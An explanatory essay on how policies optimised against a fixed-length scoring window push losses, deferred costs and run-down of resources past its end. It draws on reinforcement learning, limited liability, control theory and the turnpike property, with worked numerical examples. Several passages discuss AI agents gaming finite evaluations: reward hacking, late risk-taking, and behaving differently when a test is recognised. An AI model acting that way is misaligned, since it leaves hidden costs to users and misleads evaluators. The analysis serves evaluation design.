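# Finite scoring windows and terminal effects: how optimised policies move risk past the end of an evaluation

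## What is a scoring window, and how can a policy gain from its end?

Nearly every evaluation has an end point, and nothing that happens after it affects the score. A fund manager's bonus depends on returns up to 31 December, and a test of a software agent ends after thirty actions or when its budget runs out. Leaving out later events does little harm until someone uses the score to train a system or pick a winner. A policy that pushes its losses past the end point then looks better than it is, and the training or selection tends to favour it. Operations researchers have written about this problem since at least 1980 and call it "end effects". It also occurs in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and among people whose pay depends on a yearly result.

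### Windows, horizons and lags

A *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey of planning under uncertainty, define it as a mapping from everything an agent has observed and done so far to its next action. A trained neural network is a policy, and so is a shop's rule for reordering stock. The *score* is the number an evaluator computes from the results, and the *scoring window* is the span of time, steps or tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) whose results count towards the score. Not every window has a fixed length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three kinds of training run, or "episode": those with a fixed number of steps, those that end when the agent signals completion, and open-ended ones that continue until the tokens or clock time run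 out.

On a finite horizon, the evaluator adds up rewards minus costs over a set number of steps and then stops. An infinite horizon has no last step, so the total can grow without limit, in which case comparing totals no longer separates good policies from bad ones. The usual solution is discounting, which multiplies each result by a fixed factor γ, smaller than 1, for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. Boutilier and colleagues point out that discounting also suits a process that may end at any step with probability 1 − γ, such as a robot that can break down. They also mention the indefinite horizon, where the agent works until it reaches a goal and nobody can fix the number of steps beforehand.

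Discounting and a finite window both reduce the weight of future outcomes, but in different ways. Under discounting, a penalty five steps away has the same weight at every step. A finite window counts that penalty in full while at least five steps remain, and ignores it when fewer remain. A policy can therefore gain by behaving differently near the end. A change in behaviour that occurs because nothing after the end counts is called a *terminal effect*.

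The *planning horizon* is how far ahead the policy, or the training that produced it, takes consequences into account. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, distinguish it from the evaluation horizon, which the task imposes and which is often longer. On a well-known set of Atari games, for example, evaluators count every point equally however late it comes, but developers typically train with a discount on later points. A planner with an inaccurate model of the world adds a little error with every step it looks ahead, so planning over a shorter horizon can give better results even when they are measured over the longer one.

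The planning horizon can also differ from the window in games between people. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) models an investor and a trustee who play ten rounds and look zero, two or seven rounds ahead, never past the end of the game. Although the window is the same for all players, the end of the game starts to shorten the plans of a player who looks seven rounds ahead before the game is half over, but affects one who looks two ahead only in the last couple of rounds.

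A short planning horizon and a terminal effect both produce short-sighted choices, but only the terminal effect depends on how close the end of the window is. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple fork with no end date, where the agent takes one branch when γ is below 0.5 and the other when it is above, although the rewards stay the same. An agent with a low γ is short-sighted all the time. A policy whose planning horizon reaches well past the window, because it gives weight to later results for some reason other than the score, may show no terminal effect.

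The last term is *lag*, the time between an action and the cost or benefit it causes. Software agents produce lags constantly. For example, an agent asks a service to change a record, and the service acknowledges the request before the change happens. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, observe that "visible at the endpoint", "committed within 24 hours" and "eventually committed" therefore describe different outcomes, although an evaluator might loosely call any of them success.

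### Three ways to gain

One way a policy can gain from the end of a scoring window is to take a risk whose losses would come after it. An insurance salesman whose bonus depends on this year's premiums can sell underpriced flood cover in December and leave his successor to deal with the spring claims.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example of a related case. An AI assistant has one answer left to give, and the user's goodwill stands at 10 points. A vague request for more detail always earns 1 point. A moderately detailed answer earns 10 points 90% of the time and otherwise loses 20, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer earns 10 points 95% of the time and otherwise loses 100, for an average of 4.5. The moderate answer is therefore the best choice. But if the user leaves when goodwill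 reaches zero, the assistant can lose no more than the 10 points it has. Both possible losses shrink to 10, the averages rise to 8 and 9, and the very detailed answer becomes the best choice.

Economists call such a cap on the losses charged to an agent *limited liability*. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also identify an opposing incentive: an agent that loses everything forfeits its later rewards too, so it has a reason to be careful while many rounds remain, but not in the last round. Their cap comes from an empty account, whereas a window that closes before the losses arrive removes them from the score altogether. The averages would then be 9 and 9.5. Somebody still bears the loss. In their financial example, the agent owes nothing for the debts left at the end, but the person who commissioned it may.

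Deferral can raise a score without a gamble. For example, a household that wants a high bank balance on New Year's Eve can pay its December heating bill in January. The cost is certain, and only its date changes. If the bill is for 100 and the delay adds a fee of 20, the New Year's Eve balance is 100 higher, but the household ends up 20 poorer. Deferral raises the score despite almost any surcharge, as long as the surcharge also falls after the window closes, so it can waste resources as well as hide costs. An *outstanding liability* is an expected cost that someone has already caused but that has not yet arrived when the window closes. The unpaid heating bill is one, and so are the future claims on the flood policies.

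The remaining way to gain from the window's end is *run-down*, which means using up something that would be valuable later or skipping an investment that would bring benefits later. For example, a tenant farmer in the last year of a lease can crop the field heavily and buy no manure.

*Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes skipped investment in the models that governments use to plan energy systems. Such a model chooses what to build over several decades, up to a fixed final year, at the lowest total cost. For a plant built shortly before that year, it counts the full construction cost but only the benefits that arrive before the end. Suppose a wind farm costs 30 to build and saves 2 a year in fuel for 25 years, so it saves 50 in all and is worth building. If it is built ten years before the final year, the model counts only 20 of those savings and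 leaves out the other 30. Without some correction, it rejects the wind farm. According to the paper, this distortion favours options that are cheap to build and expensive to run, such as gas turbines, over solar, wind and hydropower.

These forms can overlap. For example, skipping an oil change wears down an engine and is also a gamble on when it will seize.

### What the effect needs

A policy can push consequences past the end of a scoring window only if they arrive with a delay. Casheekar and Tangirala tested the effect of delay by replaying a fixed series of software calls, with no AI model choosing anything. They varied how long a service took to carry out a requested change and when they took the score. With no delay, the score at the end of the run matched the final outcome in all 50 trials. With delays of 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds, it was wrong in all 150 trials because the scoring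 came before the change. In this experiment the early score was too low, recording 50 successes in 200 trials when waiting for the outcome showed 200. Because Casheekar and Tangirala built in the delays, these counts don't show how often such errors occur in real tests, but they do suggest asking how real tests handle unfinished operations before scoring. The public documents of six of the ten agent benchmarks they reviewed don't explain this. The sample was hand-picked and coded by one person, and evaluators may well take more care in the private versions.

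Lag makes a score wrong, but a policy can gain from the error only if it influences which costs fall after the end of the window. It can do this by delaying a cost or by choosing actions whose costs come late over actions whose costs come early. If the same costs arrived late whatever anyone did, every policy's score would be too high by the same amount and their ranking would not change.

The effect also needs something that selects for the score. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026) separates the score from the selection. In a simulated economy of the kind macroeconomists use, the researchers replaced the learning system with actions they had chosen by hand and compared each with doing nothing. They found that an intervention with a plausible long-run stabilising effect can get a worse score over a short horizon, which they called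 a "reward-horizon inversion". Under stagflation, even the direction of this result depends on how much weight the score gives to inflation and how much to output. No learning had taken place, so the inversion was a property of the score alone. It would alter behaviour only once a person or a program began to choose actions by that score.

The selector can be a planner with a known end date, such as the energy model or the farmer with a lease. It can also be training on episodes of fixed length. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) note in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that such training counts only rewards up to the time limit, and that an agent could therefore learn to take more risks as the limit approaches. They illustrate this with a toy problem called the Last Moment. The agent starts in a safe place where it earns nothing. It may jump once to another place and earn 1 point,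 but it can never leave, and it loses 1 point for every further step there. The best policy is to stay put until the final step and then jump, which earns 1 point. If the evaluator counted one more step after the jump, the total would be 0, and with two more it would be −1.

Finally, the selector can be a person who tries many policies and keeps the one with the top score. In this case, the policy needs no intention and no information about the date or the length of the trial. For example, a haulage firm might compare a hundred maintenance schedules over six months and adopt the cheapest. Some of the schedules happen to leave out oil changes, which saves money immediately but ruins engines in the second year. One of those schedules will probably win because the trial ends before the engines fail.

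Computer scientists who evolve programs through copying, random variation and selection have seen the same effect. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) points out that evolution lacks foresight and intention, yet regularly finds ways to score highly that the experimenters never intended. In one of its anecdotes, simulated creatures selected for speed evolved to be tall and fall over, turning the potential energy of their height into motion. This run-down of stored energy scores well only if the evaluation ignores what the creature can do after it has fallen.

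Having a clock affects the form the gain takes. In the Last Moment problem, an agent that cannot tell how much time remains cannot save its jump for the final step, so its best option is to stay where it is. The maintenance schedule needs no clock. The costs of leaving out the oil arrive after a delay longer than the whole trial, so leaving it out improves the score at any point. The schedule would go on leaving out the oil long after the trial, and its behaviour would not visibly change near the end, so an observer who looked only for odd behaviour in the final days would miss the problem.

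This behaviour is not a fault if the task ends when the window closes. A sprinter who collapses just past the finishing line has still run the race correctly. It becomes a problem when an evaluator uses a short window to judge something that will continue afterwards. Pardo and colleagues distinguish tasks that have a time limit by nature from tasks that go on indefinitely and are given a limit only for convenience in training.

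### Honest error and behaviour under test

A short test can miss late failures. If an engineer tests a pump for a week and its bearing fails in the third month, the engineer has made an honest error, because nobody chose that bearing for its ability to last a week. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly warns that evaluations intended for shorter-horizon models may miss unwanted actions by models that work alone for long periods. If the engineer instead tests fifty designs for a week each and orders the cheapest survivor, the selection favours thin bearings that last the week but fail later, so the test contributes to failures it cannot detect. A longer test would expose the bad bearing in either case, but only in the second would it also change which design wins. To see that change, the engineer would have to repeat the selection under the longer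 test.

A policy may also behave differently because something in its surroundings marks the situation as a test. For example, restaurant staff may scrub the kitchen when an inspector walks in, and they would clean it just as well whether the visit lasted one hour or two. A terminal effect depends on the date and can occur without the policy recognising a test. A salesman with a year-end target may show it every December in the course of ordinary work. The two can occur together, since a policy that recognises a test may also be able to work out when it will end.

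## Why does optimising a fixed-window score move risk to the last periods?

A planner that knows when scoring stops can find its best policy by *backward induction*, which starts from the last day and works back to the first. On the last day, the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. On each earlier day, it adds each action's immediate reward to the value of the next day that would follow, and picks the action with the highest total. The terminal effect arises because consequences after the last day are not scored, so they don't enter any of these totals.

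### Working backwards

Let s be the state, meaning a description of the situation at the start of a period. Let V_t(s) be the highest expected score that any policy can still collect from period t up to the final period T. Then

V_t(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + E[V_{t+1}(s′)] }, with V_{T+1}(s) = 0 for every s,

where r(s, a) is the expected reward in the current period, s′ is the state that comes next, and E is the average over the possible next states. The rule relating each V to the next is a theorem of the mathematician Richard Bellman, and *CertRL* (2020) proves it in Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

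Whoever defines the score chooses to set V_{T+1}, the value after the last period, to zero. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes backward induction as starting from a terminal cost function, which can assign a different cost to each final state. A score that only adds up rewards up to T assigns zero to every final state. A shop with full shelves and no debts then has the same V_{T+1} as a shop with empty shelves and a lawsuit pending. Backward induction computes each earlier V from the later ones, so the zero affects every decision whose consequences reach past T.

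The zero comes from a standard definition of return. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, defines the simplest kind of return as the sum of rewards up to a final step. After that step the task resets, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. This suits chess, where each game starts from the same position, but not a shop, whose results in January depend a good deal on what it did in December.

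In the chapter, the state must also include everything about the past that affects the future. A debt due after T doesn't affect any reward the planner counts, so the planner can leave the debt out of the state without lowering its score.

If there is no last period, the best policy need not depend on the date. Boutilier and colleagues cite Ronald Howard's 1960 result that, with discounted rewards and an infinite horizon, at least one optimal policy always makes the same choice in the same state, because the number of periods remaining never changes. With a finite horizon, the best choice generally depends on how many periods are left. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026), a physics paper that uses the same method, divides the best finite-horizon policy into a phase that does not depend on the date and a later phase, when few rewards remain, that does.

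### A thirty-day example

Suppose the window is 30 days long and the policy chooses between two actions each day. The safe action earns 1. The risky action earns 1.5 immediately but has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 10 ten days later. The expected loss is 1, so the risky action is worth 0.5 on average, half as much as the safe one.

A loss caused on day 30 would arrive on day 40, after scoring has stopped, so the risky action is worth 1.5, the safe one is worth 1, and the planner takes the risk. A loss from an earlier choice may arrive on day 30, but the planner can no longer prevent it, so it doesn't affect the choice. The same reasoning applies to every day back to day 21, whose loss would arrive on day 31. These ten days are worth 15 in total. A loss caused on day 20 would arrive on day 30 and count in full, so the risky action is worth only 0.5 and the planner plays safe, as it does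 on every earlier day. The best possible score is therefore 20 + 15 = 35.

| Policy | Score on day 30 | Expected value once all losses have arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 30 | 30 |
| Safe on days 1–20, risky on days 21–30 | 35 | 25 |
| Always risky | 25 (expected) | 15 |

The policy with the highest score leaves a liability of 10 when the window closes. Counting that liability turns its apparent gain of 5 over the safe policy into an expected loss of 5.

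Every run of this policy scores exactly 35, whatever the risk, because all the losses it can cause fall outside the window. Watching for another ten days would help, but a single run might still mislead. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten gambles goes wrong and the total stays at 35, a 39% chance of exactly one loss, which lowers the total to 25, and a 26% chance of two or more losses.

A larger loss would not change the policy either. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 10, the policy would still score 35, but its true expected value would be −965. The effect also doesn't depend on chance. If the risky action caused a certain loss of 1 ten days later, instead of a chance of losing 10, every average would stay the same and the planner would make the same choices, but it would be deferring a known loss rather than taking a risk.

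The lag determines how many days the planner takes the risk. If the lag is three days, it takes the risk on the last three days, and if there is no lag, it never takes the risk.

### Losses the agent cannot pay

The planner in the thirty-day example escapes its losses because they arrive late. Under limited liability, an agent can also escape part of a loss that arrives immediately. Jarne Ornia and colleagues study this case with a survival-budget model. The agent has a budget b, and each reward R, positive or negative, is added to it. The budget cannot fall below zero, so it changes by the larger of R and −b, which they call the clipped reward. When the budget reaches zero, the agent stops and collects no further rewards.

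The value of a policy is then the expected clipped reward now plus the expected value of all later rounds, which counts only if the budget is still above zero. The value of later rounds is the agent's only reason for caution, and it is zero in the last round.

In the AI assistant example from the previous section, the assistant had 10 points of goodwill left in the last round. Clipping made the very detailed answer the best choice, although the moderate answer has the higher true average. The moderate answer can lose only 20 points and the very detailed one 100, so goodwill beyond 20 points adds to the possible loss from the very detailed answer alone. The moderate answer becomes the better choice only when the assistant has more than 50 points. The expected gain from the last round also falls from 9 points with 10 points of goodwill to 7 with 50, because the assistant has more to lose.

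A theorem in the same paper, Theorem 3, gives a general condition for this kind of risk-seeking. For each action, take the average reward but count every bad outcome as zero. For the assistant this gives 1, 9 and 9.5. Call the action with the highest such figure the optimistic action. The theorem states that an agent with a small enough budget b will choose the optimistic action over another action a if

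lead ≥ (highest future value) × P(a turns out well) − (lowest future value) × P(the optimistic action turns out well) + b.

Here the lead is the difference between the two optimistic averages, and the future values are the most and the least that the agent could expect from the remaining rounds, depending on its budget. While many rounds remain, the highest future value is large and the condition is hard to meet. In the last round both future values are zero, so the lead only has to be at least b. An agent with almost no budget left will therefore choose the optimistic action at the end, however bad that action's bad outcomes are.

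The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the assistant's last round, the very detailed answer leads the moderate one by 0.5, so the theorem guarantees the gamble only up to half a point of goodwill, while direct calculation shows that the assistant still gambles up to 50.

A low budget has the opposite effect when the end is far away. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with little left and many rounds to go can choose the option most likely to keep it going, even if that option earns less. With a large enough budget, the agent chooses the option with the highest true average. In their chart of optimal policies for different horizons and budgets, the risky choice disappears somewhere between horizons of 100 and 200 rounds. Those numbers depend on the payoffs in the example, so they can't be used to estimate how long a real task would have to be for the same to happen.

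They also describe a simpler game in which the gamble is attractive only because losses are capped. A silver coin always pays $1. A gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so it averages zero without the cap. A player with $1 and one round left can lose only that dollar, which makes gold worth $4.50 on average and silver $1. With three rounds left, gold is still the slightly better opening choice, with an expected final balance, calculated backwards from the last round, of $6.88 compared with $6.50 for silver. With ten rounds left, silver is better.

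Limited liability can encourage risk-taking even without a lag, but only when the agent is close to the limit of what it can lose. By contrast, the planner in the thirty-day example would take its late risks however rich it was.

### A pass mark

Many evaluations reduce the total score to a pass or a fail. The terminal value is then 1 if the total has reached the pass mark and 0 if it hasn't, and points have no other value.

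Suppose a candidate has one step left and needs three more points to pass. The safe action earns one point for certain. The gamble earns three points with a probability of 20% and otherwise loses ten, for an average of −7.4. The gamble is the best choice because it is the only way to pass. It would still be the best choice if it risked losing a thousand points, because a candidate cannot do worse than fail. With three steps left, the candidate could have taken the safe action three times and passed for certain.

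Investors who need a fixed sum by a fixed date face the same problem. In *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals*, Campbell, Capponi and Parashar (2026) analyse a one-period case where an asset rises or falls with equal probability and a household can stake up to everything it owns. A household that already has the target amount is certain to reach it by taking no risk. One with at least half but not all of it has a 50% chance, so a household at 55% of the target has the same chance as one at 95%. A household with less than half has no chance. In their full model, a household with less time before its deadline takes more risk, an effect they call deadline pressure.

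If the investor can trade continuously, the risk near the deadline grows without limit. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) gives a formula, due to Browne, for the share of wealth to put into a risky asset in order to maximise the chance of reaching a target by time T:

share = φ(ν) / (Φ(ν) × σ × √(T − t)).

Here σ is the asset's volatility and T − t is the time left. Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the normal distribution, and ν is the point at which Φ equals current wealth divided by the target, both in present-day terms. Suppose an investor has 90% of the target and the asset has a volatility of 20% a year. With a year to go, the formula puts about 98% of the investor's wealth into the asset. If the investor is still at 90% with a month to go, the position is about 3.4 times total wealth, so most of it is borrowed. With one trading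 day left, it is about 15 times. The asset's expected return does not appear in the formula, so it affects the chance of success but not the size of the bet.

In the final moments, this investor's chance of success approaches 90%, and the remaining 10% is the chance of losing everything. *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) calls this "essentially an all-or-nothing strategy", and *Hedging Goals* (2021) objects that it ignores the investor's appetite for risk. The formula assumes unlimited borrowing and continuous trading, so no real investor could follow it to the end. The direction of the effect is the same without those assumptions, as in the example of the candidate who needs three points.

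When there is a pass mark, people who are behind gamble, while people who have already reached it avoid all risk, even risks worth taking. An evaluator who looked only at average risk might see no change.

The same pattern appears in games. In Guess Who?, two players race to identify a hidden character by asking yes-or-no questions. A question that splits the remaining candidates in half needs the fewest turns on average, but *Optimal Strategy in "Guess Who?"* (2015) shows that a player who is far behind should ask a riskier one. With 16 candidates left against an opponent's 4, the best question picks out two of the 16. The chance of a yes is only one in eight, but a yes leaves the player with two candidates. *Optimal strategy in the game Risk or Safety* (2026) analyses a coin game in which a player scores by tossing heads and can either bank the points or keep tossing. If the opponent needs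 one more point and the player needs three, trying for all three in a single turn wins 22% of the time, compared with 13% for banking one or two points on the way.

### What the results depend on

The thirty-day policy can make the switch on day 21 only if its inputs show how much time is left, for example through the date or a step counter. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) notes that a finite-horizon problem becomes one with fixed rules if time is part of the state. Without that information, the policy has to treat all days alike. It then plays safe every day, because that scores 30 while always taking the risk scores 25.

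That protection disappears if the lag is long. Each extra day of lag moves one more day's losses out of the window, so the always-risky policy scores 15 plus the lag in days. When the lag exceeds 15 days, that policy outscores the safe one, and a policy without access to the date takes the risk on all thirty days. Hiding the date then makes the outcome worse. With a lag of 20 days, a policy with access to the date is safe for ten days and risky for twenty, for a true value of 20, compared with 15 for a policy without it.

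Gambling for a pass mark can occur without a deadline. The two games above have no fixed last turn, but an opponent may be about to win. In casino games, it can occur without an opponent too. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* reviews results on "bold play", in which a gambler always stakes everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. In standard games with odds against the gambler, bold play gives the best chance of reaching the goal, because every additional bet gives the house another chance to win. On an American roulette wheel, a player with 50 chips who needs 100 succeeds 47% of the time by betting them all on red, but only about 0.5% of the time by betting one chip at a time. The result has exceptions, for example when the chance of winning a bet depends on how much the gambler has.

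A planner also needs a reasonably accurate model of the losses that fall inside the window. If its model assumes losses take five days to arrive when they really take ten, the planner takes the risk only on the last five days, and the true value rises from 25 to 27.5. If its model puts the chance of a loss at 4% when it is really 10%, the planner takes the risk every day, so the terminal effect disappears and the true value falls to 15. Uncertainty about the lag may change very little. If a loss is equally likely to arrive after any number of days from 1 to 20, the planner still does best by taking the risk on the last ten days, though its expected score falls to 32.75 because some losses now arrive in time to count.

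A system that learns by trial and error needs no model of what happens after the window, and it may learn to take late risks more easily than it learns early caution. On days 21 to 30, the risky action always scores exactly 0.5 more than the safe one. On earlier days it scores 0.5 less on average, but it still comes out ahead nine times out of ten, and the occasional loss of 10 makes the results very noisy. Even a learner that could match each loss to the day that caused it would need well over a hundred tries to distinguish the average difference clearly from the noise.

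The results on limited liability depend on stronger assumptions. Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume a single resource, known probabilities and an agent that calculates perfectly. The agent also needs to know that its losses are capped to have a reason to exploit the cap, and it needs to see its budget to know when to do so.

Finally, all these policies follow from maximising the score completely. An evaluator who compares only two candidates, always safe and always risky, will choose always safe, because the policy that switches on day 21 isn't one of the options. A policy may also give some weight to results that the score omits. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, represent this with a number λ between 0 and 1 for how closely an agent follows the evaluation rather than what the evaluator wants. The agent gives qualities that the evaluation doesn't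 measure only 1 − λ of their proper weight, and Wang and Huang prove that it puts too little effort into them whenever λ is above zero.

Wang and Huang's model does not include time, but the same weighting fits the thirty-day example if the unmeasured quality is whatever happens after day 30. A late risky action is then worth 1.5 − (1 − λ), compared with 1 for the safe action, so the policy takes the risk only if λ is above 0.5. Wang and Huang find some neglect at every λ because their agent can shift its effort by small amounts, whereas the planner in the example has only two actions.

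Giving later results partial weight makes the size of the loss matter again. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 10, the policy takes the late risk only if λ is above 0.995. A small weight on results after the window is therefore enough to prevent the largest losses in this example, but not the moderate ones.

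## What do control theory and game search say about the end of a horizon?

Control engineers and chess programmers also have to stop calculating at some point, and both have studied what goes wrong near that point. Engineers can say exactly how a planner values what is left at the end and how far back the distortion reaches. Chess programs show what happens when a planner faces the same hidden loss on every move.

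### The value of what is left over

Optimal control studies how to steer a system at the lowest total cost. At each step t, the system is in a state x_t, such as a reservoir's water level, and the planner chooses a control u_t, such as how much water to release. The next state is x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t). The planner minimises the sum of the stage costs ℓ(x_t, u_t) over T steps, plus a terminal cost φ(x_T) that depends only on the final state.

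The *shadow price* of the state, λ_t, is the change in the lowest achievable remaining cost if the state at step t is one unit higher. For a single state variable without constraints, it obeys

λ_t = ∂ℓ/∂x + (∂f/∂x) × λ_{t+1}, with λ_T = φ′(x_T).

An extra unit of state changes both the current stage cost and the next state, which has its own shadow price. The *transversality condition* sets λ_T, the shadow price at the end, equal to the slope of the terminal cost. The survey *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) gives a general version that also covers constraints on the final state. If the planner sets no terminal cost and leaves the final state free, λ_T is zero, so an extra unit of anything left at the end has no value.

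Only the slope matters. A bonus of 1,000 for finishing in any state at all would change the score but none of the decisions.

Suppose a reservoir holds enough water for three evenings of generation, no rain falls, and the turbine can use only one evening's share at a time. The power from one share sells for 40, 70 and 20 euros on the three evenings of the plan and for 90 on the fourth. The best three-evening plan runs the turbine every evening and earns 130 euros. Saving the third share for the fourth evening would raise the four-evening total to 200 euros. The three-evening plan still uses that share on the third evening, and would do so even if the price were one cent, because water has a shadow price of zero after the third evening.

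*Dynamic Energy Management* (2019) explains that the optimal plan for a battery also almost always ends with it empty, unless there is a condition on the final charge, because any energy left could have replaced some generator output. *Virtual Linking Bids for Market Clearing with Non-Merchant Storage* (2023) notes an exception when the price in the last period is negative, because the market then pays the battery to charge.

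People who build such models add rules to prevent this problem. *Optimal Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning Addressing Short-Term Constraints* (2019) requires every hydro reservoir to finish at its starting level, because the model would otherwise use up the water to save fuel at thermal power stations. *Power System Transition Planning* (2025) adds end conditions for the upper and lower reservoirs of pumped-storage plants.

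### A controller with one step left

A small example shows how the zero at the end works its way back through a plan. Let x be the deviation of a machine from its target. Left alone, the deviation grows by 20% per step, and a correction u is added to it:

x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t.

The stage cost is x² + u², which penalises both deviations and corrections, and there is no terminal cost. This is a linear-quadratic problem, so the best control has the form u = −Kx, where the gain K may depend on the number of steps left.

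With one step left, the correction affects only the final state, which costs nothing, so the cheapest correction is zero. With two steps left, the planner chooses u to minimise u² + (1.2x + u)², which gives u = −0.6x. The remaining cost, including the current x², is then 1.72x². In general, if the remaining cost from the next step onwards is P times the square of the next state, the best gain is

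K = 1.2P / (1 + P),

and the remaining cost from the current step is (1 + 1.44P / (1 + P)) times x². The calculation starts from P = 0 at the end and works backwards.

| Steps left | P for the next state | Gain K | The deviation is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.200 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 1.720 | 0.759 | 0.441 |
| 4 | 1.911 | 0.788 | 0.412 |
| No end | 1.952 | 0.794 | 0.406 |

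The shadow price of a deviation x is 2Px, which is zero at the end of the horizon and approaches 3.90x at earlier steps. Far from the end, the controller has a gain of 0.794 and removes more than half of any deviation at each step. In the last step it does nothing, which leaves the unstable machine uncontrolled. If nobody takes over afterwards, the deviation grows more than sixfold in ten steps.

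The saving is small compared with the harm. Over the last two steps, the optimal plan costs 1.72x², while a controller that kept its gain at 0.794 would cost 1.90x², so the plan saves 0.18x². But it ends with a deviation of 0.72x instead of 0.17x. Even if an ideal controller takes over immediately, the remaining cost is 1.01x² instead of 0.05x², an increase of 0.96x². This happens because the plan omits corrections whose benefits would come after the horizon. It involves no gamble, since nothing in the example is random.

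A terminal cost can make a planner hurry to get rid of what it still holds near the end of the horizon, rather than neglect it as a planner with a free end state does. Lorig (2026), in *Optimal Control of the Ethena Yield-Bearing Stablecoin*, models a cryptocurrency scheme that holds ether and sells futures against it to earn income. One version of the scheme runs forever, and the other maximises wealth up to a fixed date, when it pays a cost for liquidating whatever it still holds. Near that date, the second version has an urgency to sell that the first lacks.

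### The turnpike

In the table, the gain is close to its limit four steps from the end. Starting two steps from the end, each step back reduces the difference from that limit by a factor of about six. A plan for a thousand steps would use almost the same gain for all but the last few.

Optimal plans with the *turnpike property* first move the system towards its best steady state, then keep it close to that state for a long time, and often leave it near the end. Economists named this pattern in 1958 after American toll roads. On a long enough journey, the best route is to drive to the turnpike, stay on it for most of the way and leave it near the destination.

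Faulwasser and Grüne define the property by limiting how many steps the optimal plan can spend further than any given distance ε from the steady state. The limit can depend on ε, but it must be the same for every horizon length and every starting point considered. If the horizon doubles, almost all the extra steps therefore fall in the middle of the plan, near the steady state. In a stronger version, the distance from the steady state at step t of a horizon of length T is at most C(ρ^t + ρ^{T−t}), where C is a constant and ρ is smaller than 1. The first term shrinks as the plan moves away from its start, and the second grows as the end approaches.

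Faulwasser and Grüne's main example is a fishery. The fish density x changes at the rate x(5 − x − u), where u is the fishing rate and cannot exceed 5. The running profit is 2xu − x − 2u. The best steady state has a density of 2.75 and a fishing rate of 2.25, which earns 5.125 per unit of time. An extra unit of fish is worth about 1.27 there but nothing at the end of the plan. Faulwasser and Grüne attribute the plan's departure from the steady state to this mismatch.

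According to the equations, the fleet switches to the maximum fishing rate about 0.23 time units before the end, and the density drops from 2.75 to 1.68. The burst earns about 0.93 more than steady fishing would have in the same time. To restore the stock afterwards, the fleet has to stop fishing for about 0.18 time units, losing about 1.29 compared with never having run it down. These figures are the same for any horizon long enough for the plan to reach the steady state first.

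Faulwasser and Grüne then change the cost function and the end condition. In one variant, the planner receives a large reward for the stock left at the end, so it builds up the stock and accepts higher running costs. In another, the planner must finish at a density of 3 although the best steady density is 3.64, so it has to leave the steady state. This happens whenever the end condition differs from the steady state, in either direction.

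The turnpike property needs two main conditions. The system must be able to reach the neighbourhood of the steady state from any starting point, and time spent elsewhere must give a worse average result than time spent there. The usual technical form of the second condition, *strict dissipativity*, allows a plan to gain temporarily by running down something stored in the system, but only up to a limit.

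A short argument shows why these conditions confine the distortion. Let c be the cost per step at the best steady state. Suppose each step spent away from it costs at least α extra, apart from a total gain of at most G from running things down. Suppose also that going to the steady state and staying there costs at most D more than Tc. A plan that spends k steps away costs at least Tc + kα − G, so it can be optimal only if

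k ≤ (D + G) / α.

This bound does not depend on the horizon T. If α is 1, D is 5 and G is 15, the best plan spends at most 20 steps away from the steady state, whether it covers 50 steps or 5,000.

The thirty-day example from the previous section has the same structure, because the planner would still take the risk for only ten days if the window lasted a year. But the limit applies to time, and we can infer little from it about how much damage the policy does in those ten days.

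The argument also fails if G has no limit. A planner that can borrow any amount and repay it after the end can gain a little more with every loan, so it may never settle at a steady state. The plan also has no middle if the horizon is shorter than the opening and departure combined, which is the case from the first day for a policy whose losses all arrive after the window.

### How far ahead must a planner look?

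Many planners act only on the first part of their plan, so distortion at the end is acceptable if it doesn't change their next decision. In their review of energy-system models, Ruiz Manuel and colleagues use the term *decision horizon* for the shortest planning horizon that guarantees the first decision is unaffected. In the thirty-day example, the decision horizon is eleven days. A planner that looks only ten days ahead takes the risk on day 1, while one that looks eleven days ahead accounts for the loss and chooses the safe option.

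Long-lived investments need much longer horizons. The wind farm described earlier takes 15 years to pay for itself, so a model that counts its full cost but no savings after the final year will not build it when fewer than 15 years remain. If the model's horizon ends in 2050, it builds no such wind farm after 2035. The literature on end effects calls this treatment of costs "truncation".

Discounting shortens the decision horizon by reducing the weight of distant costs and benefits. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues give the example of a €1,000 expense in 2050, which, valued from 2010, counts as €671 at a discount rate of 1%, €142 at 5% and €22 at 10%. A high rate can make the end of the horizon almost irrelevant, but it also gives almost no weight to the interests of people living later. Modellers also adjust investment costs for the part of a plant's life that lies past the final year. The few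 studies that have checked find that the end-of-horizon distortion remains even when a model uses both discounting and this adjustment.

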